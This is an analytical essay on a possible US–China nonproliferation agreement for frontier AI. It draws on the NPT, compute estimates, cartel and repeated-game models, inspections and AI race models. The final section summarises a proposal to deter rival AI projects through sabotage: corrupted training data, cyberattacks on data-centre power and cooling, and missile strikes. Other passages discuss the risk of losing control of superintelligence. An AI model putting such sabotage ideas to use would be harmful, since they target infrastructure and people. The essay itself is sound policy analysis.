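# The United States, China and the problem of a nonproliferation agreement for frontier AI

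## Two frontier AI countries and the idea of a nonproliferation agreement

A nonproliferation agreement for frontier AI is a proposed arrangement under which most states would give up building the most capable AI systems, while a few would either keep them or take charge of a general halt. It is modeled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, came into force in 1970, and has been joined by nearly every state. The United States and China develop most frontier AI, and neither is willing to fall behind the other. An agreement would therefore need the consent of both, and of states that may distrust one or both of them.

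### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT has two classes of members. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China are nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states. Diplomats often describe the treaty as a "grand bargain" in which most states forgo nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology, more security and a promise of disarmament. Five of the treaty's articles set out these terms.

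Article I prohibits the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", including allies as well as enemies (IAEA Bulletin, *Text of the NPT*, 1985). They also may not help a non-nuclear-weapon state make its own. Article II prohibits non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving nuclear weapons, manufacturing them, or seeking help in manufacturing them (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

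Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which are the accounts, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to detect missing or diverted nuclear material. The treaty text published by the IAEA applies these safeguards to "all peaceful nuclear activities" on a state's territory or under its control anywhere. The article also bars members from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment made for processing it, unless the material is under safeguards. The treaty does not require comparable inspections of the five nuclear-weapon states.

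In return, Article IV gives members the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy (quoted in Africa Portal, 2023). Members able to help must do so, with particular regard to developing countries. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. Non-nuclear-weapon states must give up the bomb and open their facilities to inspection from the start, while the nuclear-weapon states owe them only negotiations that may go on indefinitely.

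Non-nuclear states noticed this early. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), an essay hostile to the institutions around the treaty, recounts that India refused to join and complained throughout the Cold War that the system was rigged in favour of the nuclear powers. It also recounts that the 1980 review conference ended without a final declaration because members could not agree on disarmament. When the treaty's first term ran out in 1995, the members nevertheless extended it indefinitely, without a vote. The essay treats that decision as the point at which the nuclear-weapon states abandoned their half of the bargain.

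It also reports a more favourable reading from the political scientist Joseph Nye, who argues that many states accepted unequal possession because the alternatives, a more even spread of nuclear weapons or total disarmament, would have made nuclear war more likely. Nye's conditions were that the holders should keep their weapons only for self-defence, take special care to avoid using them, preserve the independence of other states and rely less on the weapons over time. The 1995 extension fits both readings, since a government can resent a rule and still prefer it to having none.

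### What frontier AI is and who holds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a model loses this status as better ones appear, and the frontier models of 2024 are now ordinary products. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (models whose makers publish the trained parameters, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and adapt them) have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. A state that promised not to develop frontier AI could therefore wait a few months and then download something close to what it had given up, unless the agreement also included a counterpart to Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that stopped companies in the United States and China from publishing their models.

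Under such an agreement, a holder is a state that has frontier AI development on its territory and would be either allowed to keep it or put in charge of a halt. The two candidates are the United States and China; every other state is a third state. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls the AI world "bipolar". By Segal's figures, as of May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how much work linked AI chips can do together, and China had about 15 percent.

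Newer estimates of China's share are lower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, using customs records, that 72 percent of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. (Compute is the processing power, mostly in specialised chips, used to train and run AI systems.) Segal's figures rest on a different method, so the drop from 15 to 10 percent may not reflect a real decline of that size. China's share is smaller still when compute is counted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, a falling share, while five American companies owned over 70 percent.

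The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling alone could explain much of the difference. Google owns computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That puts the total near 20 million and the Chinese companies' share near 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Including them raises China's share to between 6.5 and 13 percent.

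China's domestic production will not close the gap soon. The same organisation estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. The United States is also vulnerable, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

The American lead is narrower in counts of notable models. Segal gives 40 for the United States in 2024, 15 for China and three for Europe. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 for the United States, 30 for China, five for South Korea, and one each for France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. But "notable" is a broader category than "frontier". Epoch AI's staff pick the models by hand, for advancing the state of the art but also for historical significance or frequent citation,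 and the dataset assigns a model to every country where one of its authors works. The counts therefore show where serious AI development happens, but not how many countries could build the best system in the world.

The gap between the two countries' best models is the better guide to that, and estimates of it vary a good deal. Epoch AI merges many tests into one index. On that index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag was up to nine months.

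Chinese accounts are more confident. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3 percent by the autumn, and a Tsinghua University dean who puts it at two to three months. Public rankings offer some support. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's text ranking, which is based on users' votes.

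Part of the disagreement comes from whether the gap is measured in index scores or in months. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, roughly 6 percent below the 154 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored two months later. An OpenAI model had already passed Qwen3-Max's score in April, five months before Qwen3-Max was released. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published one week after the model's release, describes how British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that required breaking into a browser's code, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in about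 20.

These tests were preliminary and covered few tasks, but they are more relevant to a treaty than users' votes, because a government considering restraint will care most about what a model could do to it. Overall, China is some months behind on broad tests, nearly level in ordinary use and clearly behind in offensive cyber work. These comparisons cover only released models, and models that companies in either country keep in-house could widen or narrow the gap.

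Private companies develop frontier AI in both countries. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and China as a country where dozens of companies build competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery firm Meituan, trained its model entirely on Chinese chips. Beijing would therefore have to bind many more firms to an agreement than Washington would, including some that few foreigners have heard of. The division between countries is also not quite as clear as the word "bipolar" suggests. Epoch AI's data list the models of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Whether Britain counts as a third state depends on whether one gives more weight to who owns the company or to where its researchers work.

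### Two versions of a two-holder arrangement

In a two-holder arrangement, the United States and China restrain themselves or each other, and jointly ask third states to abstain from developing frontier AI, but not from using it. The idea has two versions, and arguments about one often fail when applied to the other.

In the privilege version, the holders keep their frontier AI and continue to improve it, perhaps within agreed limits, while other states agree not to develop their own. This version is closer to the NPT. Third states would accept inspection of their large data centres in return for access to the holders' models, much as states accept safeguards under Article III of the NPT and get access to civilian reactor technology under Article IV. In the halt version, the holders also stop frontier development, and they jointly enforce the stop on themselves and on others.

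The halt version partly answers the charge of hypocrisy. Even after a halt, the two holders would still have their chips, engineers and stored models, and could resume far sooner than a third state could begin. Each holder would also have more to lose if the other cheated. *The Nonproliferation Complex* argues that neither superpower would have disarmed in the Cold War without absolute assurance that the other had done the same, and that only something close to a world state could have provided it. If that holds for AI, the halt version is out of reach. But absolute assurance is a demanding standard, and Washington and Moscow signed treaties limiting their arsenals with no world state to enforce them, because each judged that it would notice serious cheating in time to respond. Whether the United States and China could make the same judgment about an AI halt depends on how quickly a secret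 effort could produce an advantage, and on whether the country that got ahead could stay ahead.

The rivalry also affects third states. Suppose South Korea agrees to abstain under the privilege version, and in exchange both holders promise to give it access to their best models and not to use their lead to pressure it. South Korea is a US ally and trades heavily with neighbouring China, so it needs promises from both. Suppose its officials give each holder an 80 percent chance of keeping its word for ten years. If the two chances are independent, the chance that both keep it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent.

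They are unlikely to be independent, and the rivalry also threatens the 80 percent. If Washington suspects that Chinese companies are secretly training beyond an agreed limit, it has a reason to break the limit first, and Beijing has the same reason if it suspects American companies. South Korea's trust in the United States then depends on what Washington believes about China, which South Korean officials can neither observe nor control. If the arrangement collapsed after five years, the United States and China would still have their AI industries, while South Korea would have lost five years of building one.

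Whether a nonproliferation agreement for frontier AI could work depends on three questions. The first is whether a bargain between the United States and China could last, when each might gain by breaking it and knows the same is true of the other. The second is whether other countries would accept a privilege held by two powers, at least one of which many of them regard as a rival. They might prefer to side with one of the two, play them against each other, or build what they can while there is time. The third is how far the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a guide, since it recognised five nuclear-weapon states whose governments owned the weapons, while an AI agreement would start with two countries whose companies own the models.

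## Cartel theory: when two rivals can keep a bargain

No court could make the United States or China keep a promise to restrain its AI development. Cartels, groups of competing sellers who agree to keep prices high, face the same difficulty. Most countries ban such agreements, so members cannot sue each other for breaking them. Economists have worked out when these bargains last anyway, and political scientists have applied similar reasoning to arms control. Much depends on how much a member gains by cheating, how soon the others notice, how they can punish it, and whether outsiders can enter the market.

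### The gain from cheating and the cost of discovery

Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) starts from the fact that a cartel member earns more by secretly breaking the agreement than by keeping it. Every member wants the high price but would like to sell slightly below it. Members hold back mainly because they expect to lose future profits once the others find out and cut their own prices.

A repeated game can model this bargain. Suppose that in each period the United States and China each choose whether to hold back or race, with invented payoffs. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. In a single period, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0, so both race and get 1. Repetition can make holding back the better choice if each side responds to cheating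 by racing in every later period.

The result depends on the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a player values the next period compared with the present one. Holding back for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later period. Holding back is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. If cheating stays hidden for two periods, the cheater collects 5 twice before the punishment starts. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ², so δ must be at least about 0.71. In general, if cheating stays hidden for k periods, δᵏ must be at least 0.5. Leaders who discount the future by 10 percent per period (δ = 0.9) would gain from cheating only if they could hide it for seven periods or more.

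The betrayed side's payoff of 0 does not appear in the condition because the calculation covers only the cheater's payoffs. That payoff still matters a great deal to a cautious government deciding whether to sign.

A high enough discount factor makes restraint possible but does not ensure it. Racing forever is also stable, since neither side gains by holding back alone. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) note in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that theory offers little guidance on which of several stable outcomes an industry will reach. They also note that for collusion to last, the other members must find it in their own interest to punish a member that deviates. A return to racing easily meets that condition, because a country whose rival is racing does better by racing too.

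### Telling cheating from bad luck

Stigler's larger contribution was to treat detection as a problem of information. A seller rarely sees a rival's secret discounts. It sees only that it has lost customers, which also happens by chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds. With a fair die, the player would still lose 20 or more of them, at least 40 percent, about one time in twelve. Over 1,000 rounds, the player would practically never lose 40 percent.

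Washington and Beijing would have few chances to judge whether the other was keeping the agreement, because leading AI companies release only a few major models a year. A surprisingly good model could result from a forbidden training run or from a permitted improvement in method. Even chips are hard to count. Epoch AI's high estimate of how many were smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is more than five times its low estimate.

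Secrets known to many people tend to leak. Stigler calculated that if each customer who gets a secret discount has a 1 percent chance of revealing it to a rival, the rival has a 63 percent chance of learning of discounts to 100 customers and is almost certain to learn of discounts to 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to what an AI agreement might limit. Thousands of builders, suppliers and engineers know about a giant data centre, while perhaps ten people know about a new algorithm. If each of those ten has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance that it gets out is under 10 percent.

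Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel can hold together when its members cannot reliably detect cheating. In their model, each firm chooses how much to produce and sees only the market price, which can fall because a firm has overproduced or because demand is weak. The firms agree that whenever the price drops below a set trigger, they will all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely, and the agreement holds if that risk outweighs the gain.

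In this model, price wars break out even though no firm ever cheats. The firms know that only weak demand can have caused the low price, but they start a price war anyway because cheating would become profitable if they didn't respond to low prices. Green and Porter give an example, with figures close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s, in which a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, so the cartel spends about a fifth of its time in price wars.

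If the United States and China policed an agreement this way, they would sometimes have to go back to racing on ambiguous evidence, even when neither had cheated. That would hurt them more than a price war hurts a cartel, because prices can return to their old level, but a few months of racing would leave both countries with better models and possibly a different gap between them. Green and Porter also limit their model to industries that are stable over time and in which firms decide only how much to produce, and frontier AI meets neither condition.

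Private ownership of AI companies makes violations harder to interpret. Stigler expected a price-cutter who was caught to protest his innocence or "blame a disobedient subordinate". A government could also blame an AI company, and might be telling the truth. If Washington punished Beijing for every violation by any of the dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, it could be punishing Beijing for something Beijing had tried to prevent. But Beijing could cheat through a company if Washington accepted the excuse. Beijing would face the same problem with American firms.

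Stigler concluded that a cartel that struggles to detect cheating must either set prices only a little above the competitive level, so that members gain little by cheating, or confine itself to areas it can police. He also thought that firms would struggle to collude over "directions of research", because they have no clear best policy to agree on. By this reasoning, a workable agreement between the United States and China would be narrow, perhaps limiting the largest data centres or training runs and leaving most research alone.

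### More members, unequal members and outsiders

Two holders may seem easier to hold together than the five nuclear-weapon states, and a textbook result appears to confirm it. Ivaldi and colleagues consider n firms that sell identical products at identical cost and share a total profit π equally. Keeping the high price earns each firm π/n per period. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole market, and earns π once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement pays if

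π/[n(1 − δ)] ≥ π, that is, if δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. It rises because, as the group grows, each member has less to lose by cheating and can take more from the others.

This carries over poorly to states. A firm captures customers with a small price cut, but a state that secretly resumes AI development does not capture its rivals' AI industries overnight. A fifth member with few chips might gain little by cheating and threaten nobody. The others could also impose sanctions on that member alone, whereas a general price war hurts every firm.

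Inequality is the more serious problem for the United States and China. For two firms with unequal shares, Ivaldi and colleagues put the threshold at 1 − s, where s is the smaller firm's share, because the smaller firm has the most to gain from taking the whole market. If the two countries divided the benefits of restraint in proportion to the compute in each, 72 to 10, China's share would be about 12 percent and the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.88. But if restraint prevents a disaster that would hit both countries, they may share its main benefit about equally, whatever their shares of compute. Ivaldi and colleagues also caution that unequal shares usually result from deeper differences in cost or quality, which matter more than the shares themselves.

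Evidence on real cartels is mixed. In *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007) studied European merger cases and found that the European Commission sees a danger of tacit collusion, in which firms coordinate without an explicit agreement, mainly in markets with two roughly equal firms. But Davies and Olczak (2008) report that prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of very different sizes. Members of such cartels usually meet and talk, as the parties to an AI treaty would, which may help unequal partners stay together. The evidence is indirect, because the merger cases show where a regulator expects collusion and the prosecutions cover only the cartels that authorities caught.

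The prospect of new competitors can break up a cartel. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that it does not change what a member gains by cheating today, but it shrinks the future profits that the member would lose as punishment. In the AI example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance each period that a third state catches up, or that someone publishes an open-weight model as good as the holders' best, and that from then on both holders get 1 whatever they do. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain the bargain rises from 0.5 to 0.63, or to 0.88 if cheating stays hidden for two periods. If cheating stays hidden for two periods and the chance of an outsider catching up is above 29 percent, no discount factor is high enough.

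The two holders therefore need third states to abstain, partly because the holders' trust in each other depends on it. Third states have little reason to abstain unless the holders' bargain looks likely to last, so it is hard to secure either commitment before the other.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections could shorten the time that cheating stays hidden, but they can also expose the inspected state to attack or theft. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a model around this problem. One state can secretly invest in arms. The other can watch for this and respond by arming or attacking. A deal that relies only on spies and satellites is possible when

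δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one period's secret effort succeeds, τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and S is the total value the two sides save by having a deal. G is how much better off the cheater is after success than after punishment, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the expected loss from being caught, and the right side is the expected net gain from cheating. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold when both states can arm.

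The faster a secret effort could succeed and the more the violator would gain, the better the monitoring has to be. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing except whether a state was arming, the two sides could always make it good enough for a deal, even for a weapon that a state could build quickly and use decisively. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of a violation at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed.

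Real inspections reveal more than whether a state is cheating. If they reveal too much, the inspecting state may prefer to exploit what it has learned instead of keeping the deal. Monitoring must therefore be close enough to catch cheating but limited enough to be safe, and sometimes no level of monitoring is both.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

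The great powers limited large warships between the world wars because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. They failed to limit air forces because a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and Britain resisted the necessary inspections for fear of exposing how depleted its stocks of war material were. The United States and the Soviet Union limited what inspections would expose in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators dropped a demand for inspections "anytime anywhere" and devised a sensor for one production plant that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

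These cases show that officials worried about inspections, but not always that this worry prevented a deal. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) cites research by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista on American officials in the 1950s. Most of them doubted that they could verify disarmament, but they also thought an arms buildup would serve the United States better in any case.

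For AI, the severity of the trade-off depends on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, which takes large plants and a long time, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which a state can do quickly and hide at many military bases. Large data centres resemble the plants. Research on algorithms is more like the weapons work, and harder still to inspect safely. To check whether a company has found a better way to train models, an inspector would have to read its code and would then know the method, whereas a nuclear inspector can count barrels of uranium without acquiring any.

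Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky when civilian firms own the sites and the country already publishes much about itself. The same inspection would therefore probably be riskier for China, whose government conceals more, than for the United States. Even so, an American data centre may hold a company's most valuable secrets or run software for the military.

States can make do with less intrusive inspections if they restrict civilian activity as well. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, which would have made violations easy to see, but at great cost to their economies. A cap on all large computing facilities, whatever their use, would also make violations easy to see, at a similar economic cost.

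### Holding out for better terms

A high discount factor makes a bargain easier to keep, but it can also make states slower to reach one. In Fearon's model, states first bargain over which agreement to adopt, then enforce it in a repeated game like the one between the United States and China above. States that value the future more lose more by breaking the agreement, but they also gain more by holding out for better terms at the start.

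In Fearon's model there are two possible deals, one better for each side, and each side waits for the other to give in. If they do not settle at once, the average wait is

(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x − y is the yearly difference to each side between its better and its worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are what each loses per year without an agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. In an example with a difference of 1, costs of 5 each and a discount rate of 10 percent, the average wait is one year. At 5 percent it is two years, and as the rate approaches zero the wait grows without limit. If the sides can also offer compromises, theory gives no clear answer, and Fearon treats long delays as a danger instead of a certainty.

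The United States and China would each have reason to hold out for better terms. A cap at present levels of compute would preserve the American lead. An equal cap would either require American companies to shut down most of their capacity or let China build up to their level. If the agreement were meant to last for decades, either choice might determine which country leads in AI throughout that time.

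Fearon finds this kind of reasoning in the early Cold War. In 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave Washington "should not be cheaply relinquished". An American government with most of the world's AI chips could reason the same way today. A Chinese government that expected to catch up would also prefer to wait.

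The side that does worse under an agreement is more tempted to break it, so lopsided terms would not solve the problem. Fearon shows that a state that loses less without an agreement is also less willing to abide by a bad one. The less a country minds racing, the more likely it is that only terms favouring it would last. But if both countries value the future highly enough, terms favouring either one can last.

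A shorter agreement, say two years with an option to renew, would be easier to settle because its terms would matter less. But each side would also have less to lose by cheating, unless both expected to renew. In talks among many states, the fear of being left out can push a reluctant state to settle. That might work on third states, but neither the United States nor China has to fear being left out, since no agreement makes sense without both.

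### The unknown payoffs

The thresholds in the worked example depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. If the payoffs stay at 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing, the lowest discount factor at which restraint lasts changes with the payoff for racing while the other side holds back, as follows.

| Payoff for racing alone | Hidden for 1 period | Hidden for 2 periods | Hidden for 4 periods |
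|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Suppose leaders have a discount factor of 0.9. If the payoff for racing alone is 5, the agreement holds even when cheating can stay hidden for six periods. If the payoff is 20, it holds only when cheating stays hidden for no more than one. The payoff for mutual racing also matters. With a payoff of 5 for racing alone and one hidden period, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the agreement falls to 0.13 if mutual racing is a disaster worth −10, and rises to 0.8 if it is worth 2.5, almost as good as restraint. A government that expects to win the race may even prefer mutual racing to restraint, and would then have no reason to make the agreement.

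Past behaviour does not reveal the payoffs either. Fearon complains that when scholars apply such games to real cases, most of the result comes from their arguments about what the states wanted. Evangelista concluded that American officials in the 1950s preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could conceivably get. Fearon read much the same record and concluded that Eisenhower and Dulles found the race costly but were holding out for better terms. The two disagreed even with decades of hindsight, and the present leaders' payoffs are harder to know. The example above also leaves out the possibility that a country which races alone for long enough gains an advantage its rival can never undo, which could matter more than any of these numbers.

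## Race models: if each side expects the winner to take all

In the repeated game, the threat of a return to racing discourages cheating. But it would not deter a country that could secretly get so far ahead that its rival could no longer hurt it. Many arguments about the United States and China rest on a winner-take-all expectation, the belief that whoever reaches some level of AI first gains an advantage that the other cannot undo.

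### A permanent win in the repeated game

Keep the payoffs of 3 each for mutual restraint, 5 for racing alone and 1 each for mutual racing, and let cheating stay hidden for one period. Now add a chance p that this hidden round wins for good, after which the winner gets 10 in every period. If it fails, the other side finds out and both race from then on. Restraint lasts if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ[10p + (1 − p)]/(1 − δ), that is, if δ ≥ 2/(4 − 9p).

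The minimum discount factor is still 0.5 when p is 0, but it rises to 0.65 when p is 0.1 and 0.91 when p is 0.2. Once p exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22, no discount factor is high enough. Even a government that valued the future as much as the present would then do better by cheating, which yields an average of 1 + 9p per period, than by restraint, which yields 3.

Restraint fails at a lower chance of winning if cheating stays hidden for longer or the prize is bigger. With two hidden periods, each offering the same chance of a win, the limit is about 12 percent per period, and with four it is 6 percent. Doubling the prize to 20 lowers the one-period limit from 22 to about 11 percent. Inspectors would have to find a secret project before it succeeded, whereas in a cartel it is good enough to find cheating soon afterwards.

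The example leaves out the chance of winning or losing during open racing. Suppose open racing always ends with one side winning permanently, and each side has an even chance. If the loser gets 0 per period, a patient government expects an average of 5 from open racing, more than the 3 from restraint, so it has no reason to hold back. If losing is a calamity scored at −10, the average is 0, and restraint can last for any p below 0.3. But a government that put its own chance of winning at 65 percent or more would expect to do at least as well by racing openly. The example also ignores accidents, sabotage and the possibility that the winner's lead does not last.

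### What a race does to safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams can gain speed by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is an extreme form of the winner-take-all expectation.

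If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. With µ = 1, two teams and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50 percent. It rises to 80 percent with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams whose enmity is half as strong. When two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

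In race models, the effect of adding competitors mostly favours keeping third states out of the race. But knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, which is a problem for a treaty with inspections, because they would show each country how close the other was. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that, in its model, this openness is more dangerous only when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In less decisive races openness helps, because rivals often discover that they are too far apart for competing to be worthwhile. Neither result covers an agreement to stop, since the teams in these models can choose only how carefully to race.

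### The argument that racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the usual premises for a race but argues that they favour cooperation. The premises are that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would give its first developer a decisive military advantage even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. Each government would then see a rival's project as a threat to its own existence and might attack before the project was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

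An advantage that large would also probably require AI to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to learn how to control it. And the few people in charge of the system would gain power over their own country as well as foreign ones. Katzke and Futerman mean this last point as a warning to Americans who support democracy, but leaders in either country who expected to be in charge of the system might count it as a benefit.

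If the dangers are great enough, each side does better under mutual restraint than by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because each side will hold back as long as it expects the other to. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 0 for holding back alone and 1 each for mutual racing. A government with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is greater than one in nine, so restraint could make sense even with quite poor verification.

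The numbers are only an illustration, and another of their examples has the opposite result. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that cares only about its survival would then build superintelligence.

The risk of catastrophe needed to turn the race into a trust dilemma depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, gives thresholds for the case in which a pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. A 10 percent risk is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, but the risk must be 50 percent if the two are equally large.

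*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that one side will eventually win even if both pause, and that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose the two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is fairly little uncertainty about the technology. By the paper's formulas, neither country will break a mutual pause if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A country will pause while the other races only if catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad. Between those thresholds, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

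When two countries are unequal, the one behind must fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will keep to a mutual pause. If the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning the race when both behave alike, it will keep to the pause once catastrophe is 0.4 times as bad as winning is good. For the country behind, the figure is 2.8. China is some months behind, so it would have to fear a loss of control much more than the United States does. Roussel and colleagues argue that such fear is growing, and cite open letters, polls and government summits since 2023. These show that experts and voters worry, but not how either country's leaders would weigh the risk against the benefits of winning.

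Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, come closest to the repeated game above. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most human cognitive work, arrives in any round with a fixed chance q and ends the game. The first country to reach it gets A and the second gets B. If either has accelerated, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Two countries moving at the same pace have even chances of being first. Suppose that a country which keeps to the slower pace while its rival accelerates has a 30 percent chance, and that the payoffs until AGI arrives are the familiar 3, 5, 0 and 1. If both sides answer cheating by racing until the end, restraint lasts when

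2(1 − q)/q + c > 0.2q(A − B) + 4(1 − q).

With no added danger (c = 0), restraint can survive a gap between first and second prize of up to 720 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round. The limit falls to 60 at 25 percent and 7.5 at 40 percent, and at 50 percent restraint fails however small the gap. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance constant, but the comparison suggests that an agreement signed while AGI seems distant could collapse as it approaches, even if neither government's aims had changed. A large shared danger makes restraint easier to sustain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) likewise finds that risks which build up over time could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

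### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Fear of catastrophe may not be enough to sustain a pause. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that militaries want the capabilities a pause would forbid, and that a treaty without verification or the threat of force would fail. They expect each superpower to disable any rival project that might give its owner lasting dominance, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as bribing insiders to corrupt training data. It could go on to open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

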